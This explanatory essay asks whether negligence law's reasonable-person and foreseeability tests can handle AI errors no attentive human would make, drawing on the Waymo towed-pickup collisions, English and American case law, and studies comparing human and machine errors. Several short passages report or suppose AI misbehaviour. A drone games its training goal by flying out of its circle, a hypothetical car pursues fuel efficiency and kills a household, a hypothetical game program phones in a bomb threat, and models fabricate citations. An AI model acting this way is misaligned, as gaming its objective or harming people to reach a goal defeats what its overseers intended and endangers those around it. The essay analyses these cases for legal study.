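# Can the reasonable person standard judge AI errors no human would make?

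## What negligence law asks, and of whom

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that requires people who carelessly injure others to pay compensation. To decide whether conduct was careless, courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries compare it with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Judges developed this test for human defendants, who look away, misjudge a gap or forget a warning. Software that learns its behaviour from data also fails in ways that no attentive person would, and lawyers disagree about how well the test works for those failures.

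A small accident illustrates the problem. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving along the shared turning lane in the middle of the road, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came up behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Reports from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, put the first collision at 10:25 (*Report 30270-7013*) and the second at 10:27 (*Report 30270-6878*).

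Nobody was hurt in the collisions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the software could wrongly predict the path of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the truck in front instead of following in its track. All 444 cars in the recall ran that software. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that the company began sending out a corrected version nine days after the collisions. Even a human driver who had never seen a pickup towed that way would have slowed down, because there was a large solid object in the lane. A non-human error is a mistake like this one, which a competent, attentive person doing the same task would practically never make.

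Suppose someone sitting in the pickup had broken a wrist. The Waymo car had no driver who could have been careless, so to win in negligence, the injured passenger would have to identify a person or company that took too little care and show what adequate care would have been. Waymo could reply, citing its own filing, that such an encounter was "exceptionally rare" and argue that nobody would have anticipated it.

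### The elements of a claim

The passenger would have to prove that each element of negligence was more likely than not. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the elements in American law as duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. English law uses much the same list under slightly different names.

Duty of care concerns whether the defendant had to take care towards this claimant at all. On a public road, the answer is obviously yes. American courts, as Choi describes them, now treat duty as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants seldom contest it. Duty is less clear where many firms stand between a system and the person it harms. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a diagnostic program in a hospital. The hospital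 very probably owes its patients a duty. It is currently unclear whether the company that prepared the training data or the developer of the underlying general model owes them one too.

Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires of this defendant in these circumstances. Causation means that the passenger would not have broken a wrist but for that breach. The passenger has to show that more careful work at Waymo, such as more testing, would have prevented the collision, and not only that the taxi caused the injury, which it plainly did. A developer may answer that no extra safety measure would have caught the error, which is hard to rebut if nobody can explain why the system produced a given output.

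A careless defendant is not liable for every consequence. Scope of liability, which American lawyers usually call proximate cause, excludes consequences that are too remote or that no one could have foreseen. Finally, the claimant must have suffered damage, normally bodily injury or harm to property. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a fine but has not committed the tort of negligence. Courts also often reject claims for purely financial loss.

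### The reasonable person

The test for breach of duty in negligence goes back to a case about a haystack fire. In 1835 Menlove built a hay rick near the edge of his land in Shropshire. The hay was in such a state that people discussed whether it would catch fire, and they warned him repeatedly over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said he would chance it. He made a chimney through the rick, but it heated up by itself, burst into flames and destroyed two cottages belonging to his neighbour, Vaughan.

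In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to show the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His counsel sought a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that he should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. The court refused and held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. Chief Justice Tindal said that individual judgment was "as variable as the length of the foot", and that a standard based on it would be too vague to be a rule. Menlove would probably have lost under his own test too, since he had understood the danger and gambled on it. But the case's lasting principle is that the standard is objective and applies even to people who cannot meet it.

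Tindal also held that the man who stacked the hay could be liable even though nobody had lit the fire. Everyone knew that hay could ferment and ignite, so by stacking it badly he was as much the cause as if he had put a candle to it. Negligence law has therefore long covered things that do harm on their own. The court asks who had charge of the thing and what that person ought to have known.

Courts adjust the standard for some defendants. They generally compare a child with a reasonable child of the same age and experience, and a blind pedestrian with a reasonably careful blind pedestrian. A doctor or lawyer has to match competent members of the profession. This standard is higher than a layperson's, but the profession largely defines it. Choi explains that a practitioner who follows an established school of thought, even a minority one, meets the standard. Courts do not defer to other trades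 in this way. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions and found that compliance with an industry standard almost never settles a case, and that departure from one is rarely enough by itself. Choi thinks the professional standard may suit AI developers better, because their methods are changing too fast for a court to identify a single reasonable practice.

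The law makes no such allowance for inexperience or weak judgment. In Nettleship v Weston (1971) the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist, a standard that Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, says a learner obviously cannot meet. In Choi's account, a court would likewise expect an unpaid hobbyist who trains AI models to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows, though not to have adopted the latest research. The line between what counts and what does not is not clean, but it fits Tindal's worry about vagueness, because a court can establish a date of birth or a loss of sight but has no way of measuring how much judgment a person had.

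In road accident cases, the reasonable person also differs somewhat from real people. Goudkamp discusses the tort scholar Patrick Atiyah's complaint that judges had "stretched" the law by demanding far more care of motorists than most drivers take. Atiyah attributed this partly to sympathy for the injured and partly to the judges' knowledge that an insurer would pay. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission similarly observed in 1984 that relatively few defendants would be liable if courts strictly applied the standard of the ordinary road user. So anyone who proposes to hold a self-driving car to the standard of a careful human driver has to say whether they mean a typical driver on the road or the much more careful driver described in judgments.

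### How much care, against what

The best-known account of how much care is enough comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York. In January 1944 a barge with a cargo of flour broke loose in the harbour after men from a tug, which had come to fetch a different barge, had adjusted the mooring lines. The flour barge's attendant was ashore, and the barge drifted off and sank. Part of the dispute was whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reduced that question to three quantities, and Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a summary for students, gives the result as a comparison:

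B < P × L

B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss if the harm happens. A defendant who omits the precaution is in breach if B is less than P multiplied by L. Courts seldom have figures for all three, and they use the formula mostly to organize the argument. With non-human errors, the main difficulty is estimating P, since it is hard to assign a probability to a failure that nobody has imagined.

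P also brings foreseeability, meaning what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated, into the question of breach. In *Blyth v Birmingham* (1856), Alderson gave the classic definition of negligence as omitting to do something that a reasonable man would do, or doing something that a prudent and reasonable man would not do. The defendant was a water company, and an exceptional frost had caused the damage. Alderson held that a reasonable man considers the temperatures of ordinary years. The company had guarded against the frosts that experience would lead prudent people to expect, so it was not negligent. Much of the argument over AI errors is about whether they resemble Menlove's hay, a hazard that everyone knew about, or the Birmingham frost.

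Foreseeability comes up at two other points in a claim. In deciding whether a duty existed, a court may ask whether the defendant could have foreseen harm to someone like the claimant. Choi expects some American courts to use this question against distant victims of free AI services, whom the developer could not have had in mind at release, and others to address the same doubt under proximate cause. In deciding the scope of liability, the court asks whether the type of harm was foreseeable. The exact chain of events need not have been foreseeable, so the outcome can depend heavily on how broadly the court describes the harm.

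Settling one of these points does not settle the others. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed extensive tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Some injury to an infant, however unlikely, is a foreseeable risk of a robot that moves around the same rooms, so the makers would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They could still win on breach if they had taken all reasonable precautions. The infant's family would then get nothing in negligence, even though everyone agreed that the robot had caused the injury.

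### Fault, defect and strict liability

Negligence concerns conduct, while product liability makes a producer answer for defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Under the United Kingdom's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, for instance, the insurer of an automated vehicle must pay for damage from an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself, and may then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The categories overlap in practice, because American courts now decide most product cases by notions of reasonableness that come close to negligence.

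A product claim over the Phoenix collisions would concern the software in the taxis. A negligence claim would concern what Waymo's engineers and managers did before they put that software on the road, and perhaps what they did in the two minutes between the collisions. Waymo's recall report describes a "defect", but in the sense used in American vehicle-safety regulation, and it contains no admission of carelessness.

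### The user, the developer or deployer, and the machine

Phoenix is a simple case in one respect, because the taxis were empty and Waymo had built the software, owned the cars and ran the service. More often, different parties hold these roles. A developer builds the system, sometimes on top of another company's model; a deployer, such as a hospital, puts it into service; and a user, such as a doctor, works with it or acts on its output.

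For a user, the court would ask whether a careful person in that position would have relied on the output, checked it or overruled it. The Law Commission finds this easy to answer when a lawyer files a chatbot's invented cases in court, because a lawyer can look a case up, but much harder when a doctor disagrees with a program that reads scans better than doctors do. For developers and deployers, the court would examine design, testing, warning and monitoring, often from months or years before the accident. In both situations the court compares people with people, so it can apply the standard without a fiction, but it may not have a clear idea of what a careful person could have known.

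A legal statement on liability for AI harms gives some guidance on how such claims would come out in England. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law, published it in July 2026. The statement does not bind any court, and few cases have reached one so far. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, reports its main conclusions on negligence. Careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so are developers of narrowly targeted applications. Developers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for uses they could not foresee.

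A court could also judge the driving itself rather than the conduct of any of these people. That question is attractive because it is easy to answer: a careful driver would almost certainly not have hit the pickup. But the software cannot pay damages. AI systems have no legal personality in English law, as the Law Commission notes, and in most legal systems only people and organisations can be sued. So a court that finds the machine drove carelessly still needs a rule that makes some person or company liable for that driving. For human employees that rule is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong even when the employer is not at fault. The Taskforce considers that English law has no equivalent for AI, because nobody can be vicariously liable for something that is not a legal person. A court or legislature that wanted such a rule would have to create it.

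Making AI systems legal persons, an option that the Law Commission calls "perhaps radical", would not be enough either. Someone would still have to choose the comparator, the person or system against which to measure the machine. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* quotes the Commission asking whether a reasonable professional is the right comparator for a system that may be better than a human at some things and worse at others. The Phoenix taxis fit that description. Two of them drove into a truck that a learner driver would have stopped for, although Waymo's own research indicates that its cars have significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

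## How machine errors differ from human errors

Whether an error counts as non-human depends on how people would have performed on the same task, not on how often the machine fails or whether anyone can explain the failure.

How often an error occurs doesn't determine whether it is one a human would make. Drivers seldom fall asleep at the wheel, but dozing off is a human mistake, while a machine can fail most of the time at something people find easy. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, set 85 visual puzzles that require several looks at a picture, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting the patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

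An error can be non-human even when engineers fully understand it. Waymo, for example, could explain why its taxis misjudged the pickup's path. But a program that misreads a blurred X-ray for reasons nobody can reconstruct may have made a mistake that many radiologists would also make.

*The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. People had also failed the rest of these items, so the model's failures on them don't count as errors no human would make.

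Machine errors are compared here with those of someone competent at the task, which matters when the task is hard. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked leading models to write a web application for practising chess endgames. The models could produce hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but they could not reliably build the whole application, most often because the chess positions were invalid. In one position, it was White's move and Black was already in check. Most people could not have written the code, but a programmer who could would have checked the positions.

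### Schneier and Sanders's account

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that weirdness sets AI mistakes apart more than their number or severity does. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. These mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. That person will also often admit to not knowing. Fatigue and distraction make people more error-prone in predictable ways. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments.

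On one account, language models sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, and their errors are spread more evenly across subjects than human errors are. A model might be as likely to make a mistake in calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

A model may also change its answer when someone alters an irrelevant detail of the question, although Schneier and Sanders point out that opinion pollsters see the same thing in people. Copies of a system run the same software, so an error can recur whenever the same situation does, as happened in Phoenix.

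These features matter for negligence because careful people do not check everything. A senior lawyer reads a trainee's draft most closely where trainees tend to make mistakes. If errors can occur anywhere and look like correct answers, that habit gives little protection, and a court will struggle to say what a careful user should have checked.

### Four kinds of case

Non-human errors sort roughly into four kinds, although some cases fit more than one.

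In misperception, the system misreads the scene in front of it, including how things in it will move. The Phoenix collisions are examples, as would be a train's detection system missing a person in plain view beside the track. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked people to rate such a system. Participants lowered their ratings by about 30 points when it missed someone barely visible, and by only about 12 more when it missed someone a human would have spotted easily. The miss itself therefore affected ratings more than whether a human would have made it.

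Fabrication means producing a specific and plausible falsehood, such as the invented court decisions that some lawyers have filed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes two explanations. First, a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training data must still get some minimum share of rare facts wrong. Second, training and testing reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, as an exam does when wrong answers lose no marks. Readers do not reliably catch these falsehoods. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent prose and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

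A system can also meet its goal as literally specified without doing what its designers intended. Engineers were training an experimental drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. When it left the circle, they carried it back to the middle, so it learned to fly out.

The last kind of error comes from relying on patterns that people cannot assess. A model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively. The pattern was in the data, but no competent doctor would conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

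### Whether people and machines fail on the same items

Schneier and Sanders offer examples and no measurements. Vision researchers had already developed a way to measure the difference, called error consistency. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), Geirhos and colleagues proposed the standard version in 2020, building on an older statistic for agreement called Cohen's kappa:

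κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items that two observers either both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected from their accuracy alone if their errors were independent. Suppose a person and a model each misjudge 10 of 100 images. By chance they would agree on 82. If they share five of their errors, they agree on 90, and κ is 8/18, or about 0.44. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

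For negligence purposes, κ is an awkward measure because a low score can reflect a model's successes where people fail. Suppose the model gets only two images wrong, and both are among the ten the person got wrong. The model has made no mistake that the person avoided, yet κ is only about 0.31. A low score on its own therefore does not prove that a model makes non-human errors.

With that caution, the scores for vision models have been fairly low. *LAION-C* (2025) reported scores between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people classifying images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, added a human baseline. They used existing records of people naming objects in distorted pictures, grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, and excluded pictures so degraded that people were guessing. People's mistakes agreed with one another's far more than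 with any model's. However, most of the models were older designs, such as ResNet and CLIP.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) showed 45 newer models 80 filled silhouettes that ten people had already tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those also matched the consistency that people show with one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the four. The other 30 had a median consistency of 78% of the human level. Greater accuracy has not generally made models err where people do, but the four show that a model can be more accurate than people and still err in the same places. The result covers one task and 80 images, so it provides little evidence about other visual tasks.

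In everyday reasoning, human and machine errors overlap more than Schneier and Sanders's account suggests. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about ordinary events. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but people and models often chose "warmer". People averaged only 71% correct, and they mostly struggled with the same categories of problem as gemma-4-12b, the model that best fitted the human data (a correlation of 0.89). Inattention does not explain people's errors well, since people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again.

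The stronger models in that experiment, DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, resembled people less. This may be partly because they no longer made the mistakes people make, a difference that would be of little concern to a court.

How hard people find an item only sometimes predicts how well a model will do on it. In *The Shared Word*, models were generally more accurate on items that had more correct human judgments. But *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade short answers, found no reliable link between human graders' disagreement on an item and poor grading by the models.

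### Whether people can predict the failures

Someone who relies on a system has usually seen it succeed and must guess where it will fail. Early experiments found that people make this guess as they would about another person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments across 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated whether a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise the estimate. Some revised estimates were badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, for example, tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording.

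The researchers used these judgments to estimate how closely eight models would match people's expectations. GPT-4 matched them best when errors did little harm. It came last when users would rely on an answer only if they were at least 99% sure of it, because its good answers made people too confident in it. The gap was small: GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392, on a scale from zero to one.

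In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) compared ChatGPT 3.5's performance on school mathematics problems with people's predictions of it. ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, against 67% for people, and its success did not correlate with how hard people found a problem. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for humans. Human difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as it affected those of the 222 participants who predicted another person's answers, so people made some allowance for the machine, but not enough.

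Dreyfuss and Raux then showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on baby food are both useless, but only the baby food answer seems bizarre. Of the parents who saw the more bizarre errors, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. The chatbot was accurate overall, so its odd mistakes were poor evidence of its quality. Jurors might likewise treat a bizarre error as proof of careless engineering.

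More recent findings are less consistent. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites one study in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance, and another in which predictions grew less reliable as systems improved. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues planted errors in the output of a diagram-drawing tool for 577 participants. People used the tool less when it failed more often, but failures on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones. The parenting experiment varied how strange the wrong answer looked rather than how easy the task was, so the two results do not quite contradict each other.

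People can also predict a machine's errors better than the machine does. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to forecast the results of scientific experiments. Human ratings of how hard each forecast would be separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but the models' stated confidence did not. People sometimes predict these failures well when they look closely at the task itself, though they do badly when they extrapolate from a few successes.

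### Which differences remain

Some of the odd errors that AI models used to make have become less common. People average 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, as Morris, Altman and colleagues report in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026).

Models have also become less sensitive to wording, some more than others. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success across ten closely related versions of an instruction. On instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the ordinary measure and 88.0% on the stricter one, while the open model Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured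 Perturbations* (2026) found that four smaller models were mostly stable when the wording changed but the meaning didn't, and did worse when instructions conflicted or a question rested on an impossible premise. People also make mistakes after small changes, as the soup problem shows, so sensitivity to wording now separates people from the best models less clearly than the other features do.

Models now give some signs of doubt. The four models in the stability study did best when information was missing or someone had made up the evidence, cases in which they correctly declined to answer. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated how likely it was to succeed, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making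 this distinction, except for Anthropic's Claude models. Asking a model how sure it is gives a user some information, but not enough to rely on.

The claim that machine errors do not cluster looks wrong, or at least badly worded. In Zhang and colleagues' exam, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of puzzle. The failures cluster by the kind of looking a puzzle requires, which a user would not think of as a topic. Xu and colleagues found that each family of vision models has its own pattern of success and failure across types of distortion. Someone who runs the right tests may therefore find a pattern in errors that look random to a user.

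Models still misread images. When Zhang and colleagues let AI agents write and run their own image-analysis code to solve visual puzzles, scores rose only to between 24.7% and 50.6%, partly because the agents often failed to notice when the code had gone wrong. The puzzles were designed to be hard for models, so the scores do not show how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph.

Whether copies of a model repeat an error depends on the type of error. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems many times and divided their errors into a systematic part, which recurs on every attempt, and a part that varies between attempts. The varying part grew as the models reasoned longer, and using a bigger model did not reliably shrink it. Two copies of a language model may therefore fail differently on the same hard problem, or one may succeed where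 the other fails. Combining several answers reduces this variation, but this helps little when an agent's actions are irreversible.

Different models sometimes share the same systematic errors. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models tended to give similar estimates of which exam questions students would find hard, and that these estimates did not match the students' actual difficulties. Checking one model's answer against another's may therefore catch fewer errors than expected.

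Mineault and colleagues see a persistent difference between models and people in long tasks. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time rose from four minutes of human work to 16 hours. The researchers compared this length with the shorter length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer one has stayed near 0.2 since GPT-4, against 0.04 for people. It would be about 0.3 if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, and it is lower if the risk falls as the work goes on. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do better because they notice when something is going wrong and change course, which the models failed to do with the chess positions. The ratio is indirect evidence, since it reflects when failures happen and not what they look like.

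### What would show that the difference had gone

Morris and colleagues propose a number for how uneven a model's abilities are by human standards. For each task, they score how far the model is above or below the human average, in units of the normal spread among people. The index is the standard deviation of those scores, so it is zero for a model with the same score on every task, whether high or low. In a worked example with two tasks, a mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an index of 1.50 and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.91.

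A falling index would be welcome but would not settle the question of negligence. Exceptional skill at mathematics raises the index without endangering anyone. The index also uses one average score per task, so it could be zero for a self-driving car that matched human drivers overall but still drove into pickups on tow trucks.

A better test would take situations from the system's real work that nearly every attentive person handles correctly, and count how often the system fails in them. If it failed no more often than attentive people do, it would, for practical purposes, have stopped making non-human errors. It would also be a good sign if people who had watched the system for a while could predict its mistakes about as well as a colleague's. Athreya and Malladi's four best models are a step towards failing as rarely as attentive people, but only on silhouettes.

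Until then, some parties will probably be better than others at anticipating these errors. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people understand one another well because they share a biology and much experience, and that this skill misleads them about AI. On this view, ordinary users should not be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, whereas developers know their systems will surprise people and can test for it. The experiments support much of this, since users extrapolate poorly and systematic testing does uncover patterns. But a test finds only the kinds of failure someone thought to look for, and a developer may not have thought of a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

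## What must be foreseeable: the error, the risk or the type of harm

Whether a developer foresaw an accident depends on how the court describes it. Perhaps nobody at Waymo had imagined a pickup towed backwards at an angle, but its engineers knew that a taxi might fail to avoid something in its lane, and anyone who puts cars on the road knows that they hit things and hurt people. A court could therefore describe the event by the error (misjudging an odd towing angle), the risk (failing to avoid an object in the lane) or the type of harm (injury in a collision). Waymo would argue for the narrowest description and an injured passenger for the broadest.

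### Type and manner in the English cases

From 1921, English courts held careless defendants liable for every direct consequence of their carelessness, however surprising. The Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, rejected that rule in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. They could have expected it to foul the wharf's slipways, which it also did, but the Privy Council held that this did not make them liable for the fire. The new test was whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", as quoted in Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' short case note, *Overseas Tankship (U.K.)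 Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961).

The result depended on what counted as a kind of damage. If the judges had treated all damage to the wharf as one kind, its owners would have won, since fouling is damage too. Instead, the judges treated fire as a separate kind. *Foreseeability Standard to Establish Negligence* records that they took a sentence from an earlier judgment about liability for shock and replaced "shock" with "fire".

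In 1966 the owners of two ships damaged by the same fire won their own case before the Privy Council. This time the trial judge found that the ship's officers would have regarded a fire as possible, though very unlikely. The Privy Council held that a reasonable man would not ignore even a small risk when stopping the spill would have cost him nothing. In the earlier case, the wharf's owners had good reason not to argue that a fire was foreseeable, because their own men had been welding above the oil. The two cases reached opposite conclusions about whether the same fire was foreseeable, mainly because the evidence was different.

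The harm must be of a foreseeable kind, but its details need not be foreseeable. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside to explore. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, was severely burned. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords still found for the boy because anyone who leaves paraffin lamps where children play can foresee burns, and the explosion was only an unusual way of causing them.

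A year later, in Doughty v Turner Manufacturing (1964), the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten chemicals at about 800°C. A minute or two later, a reaction that nobody at the factory could have known about made the liquid erupt and burn Doughty, who was standing nearby. His lawyers argued that a splash was foreseeable and that the eruption was another way for the same liquid to burn someone. The court disagreed and treated the eruption as a different danger. It is hard to see how this differs from the exploding lamp, which counted as a variation on a foreseeable burn.

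Later decisions have tended to follow Hughes. In Jolley v Sutton (2000), a council left a rotting boat on its land, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and injured his spine. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only smaller accidents, such as a child falling through the planks. The House of Lords held the council liable because children could be expected to meddle with the boat and get hurt somehow. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article on harm by autonomous AI agents, cites Hughes and Jolley as cases in which UK courts favoured claimants with personal injuries.

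On this approach, an error no human would make is usually just how a familiar harm comes about. A defendant whose system failed through an unknown mechanism would rely on Doughty, because the undiscovered chemical reaction in that case is about the closest thing in the older cases to an inexplicable output.

A principle in American law makes the choice of description less arbitrary. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, confines liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Kowert, 2017, *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*). For example, handing a child a loaded gun is careless because the child may shoot someone. If the child drops it on a friend's toe instead, the broken toe is outside that risk. Similarly, if Waymo was careless in not testing its software on vehicles in unusual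 positions, a collision with one is within the risk, whatever the vehicle's angle. The principle helps only after the claimant has identified what the developer did wrong, which is difficult when nobody can explain the error.

### How American courts divide the question

In the United States, how specifically courts describe what must be foreseeable depends on the element of the claim and on the state. Judges decide whether the defendant owed a duty. Abungu relies on a survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found that most state courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, and that most of those look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. A handful ask only whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of harm. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty.

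Juries usually decide breach, and for that question what must be foreseeable is described broadly. Cardi imagines two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. The drivers are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

Under proximate cause, the jury considers whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. According to Abungu, a claim can fail here because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because the chain of events was unexpected, or because the victim was outside the area of danger. The second ground seems to make the manner of harm relevant, although the courts found the harm foreseeable in the cases Abungu cites for unexpected chains and distant victims. In one, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track and into a passenger's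 train. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while a crew was removing the taxi.

Developers might also argue that the AI's own behaviour was a superseding cause, an intervening event so unforeseeable that it relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. Some writers have suggested that the conduct of a learning system could count as one. Kowert thinks this argument will seldom protect a developer completely, because courts now tend to divide fault among the parties instead. He also quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot blame the tiger for the mauling. By the same reasoning, an AI system's unpredictable behaviour is a poor excuse for its developer if that unpredictability is what makes the system dangerous.

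### Selbst's three senses of foreseeability

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, distinguished three things a court might require a defendant to foresee: a particular plaintiff, a particular risk and a category of harm. The article is mainly about decision-assistance tools, which make recommendations to a person, and Selbst concluded that they do not make any of the three harder to foresee.

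Selbst illustrated categories of harm with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One expert took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. Nobody had predicted the move, but it was legal in Go. If the program had phoned in a bomb threat to avoid losing, that would have been a different kind of surprise. Selbst argued that most AI errors are like move 37. A diagnostic program may fail for reasons no doctor would think of, but the patient suffers the usual consequences of a wrong diagnosis.

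The law professor Ryan Calo had imagined a case closer to the bomb threat, in which a manufacturer lets a hybrid car experiment with ways of saving fuel. The car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the exhaust kills everyone in the house. The designers had considered crashes and empty tanks but never carbon monoxide. Selbst replied that this was not yet a realistic risk, because cars are programmed only to drive.

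To illustrate particular risks, Selbst used Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's example of the drone that learned to leave its circle because people kept carrying it back to the middle. He wrote that an error like that could easily injure someone, but only if the system were fully automated. If the program had given instructions to a person with a joystick, that person would have seen that the instructions made no sense and ignored them.

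Foreseeability is simplest to establish for particular plaintiffs, because a hospital's patients and their families are the foreseeable victims of a medical mistake whether or not a computer contributed to it.

Selbst still expected claimants to lose, because users often cannot tell a wrong output from a right one. This problem concerns what care a user could have taken, so it remains even if everyone could foresee the injury. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) were less confident about foreseeability itself. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, they argued that some machine-learning systems, or the harms they cause, are not foreseeable in the legal sense, and that investors and users therefore cannot estimate their exposure to liability.

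### What changes with general-purpose agents

Selbst based his conclusion about categories of harm on the stated premise that every AI system then on the market had a limited purpose, and he thought general intelligence was many years away at best. He allowed that the category of harm might become harder to foresee if AI became more multifunctional and autonomous.

That premise no longer holds. Abungu lists agents that book flights, operate websites and desktop programs, and coordinate other agents on large software projects. A person sets the goal, and the agent decides on the steps without needing approval for each one. The person with the joystick who would have stopped the drone may therefore not be there.

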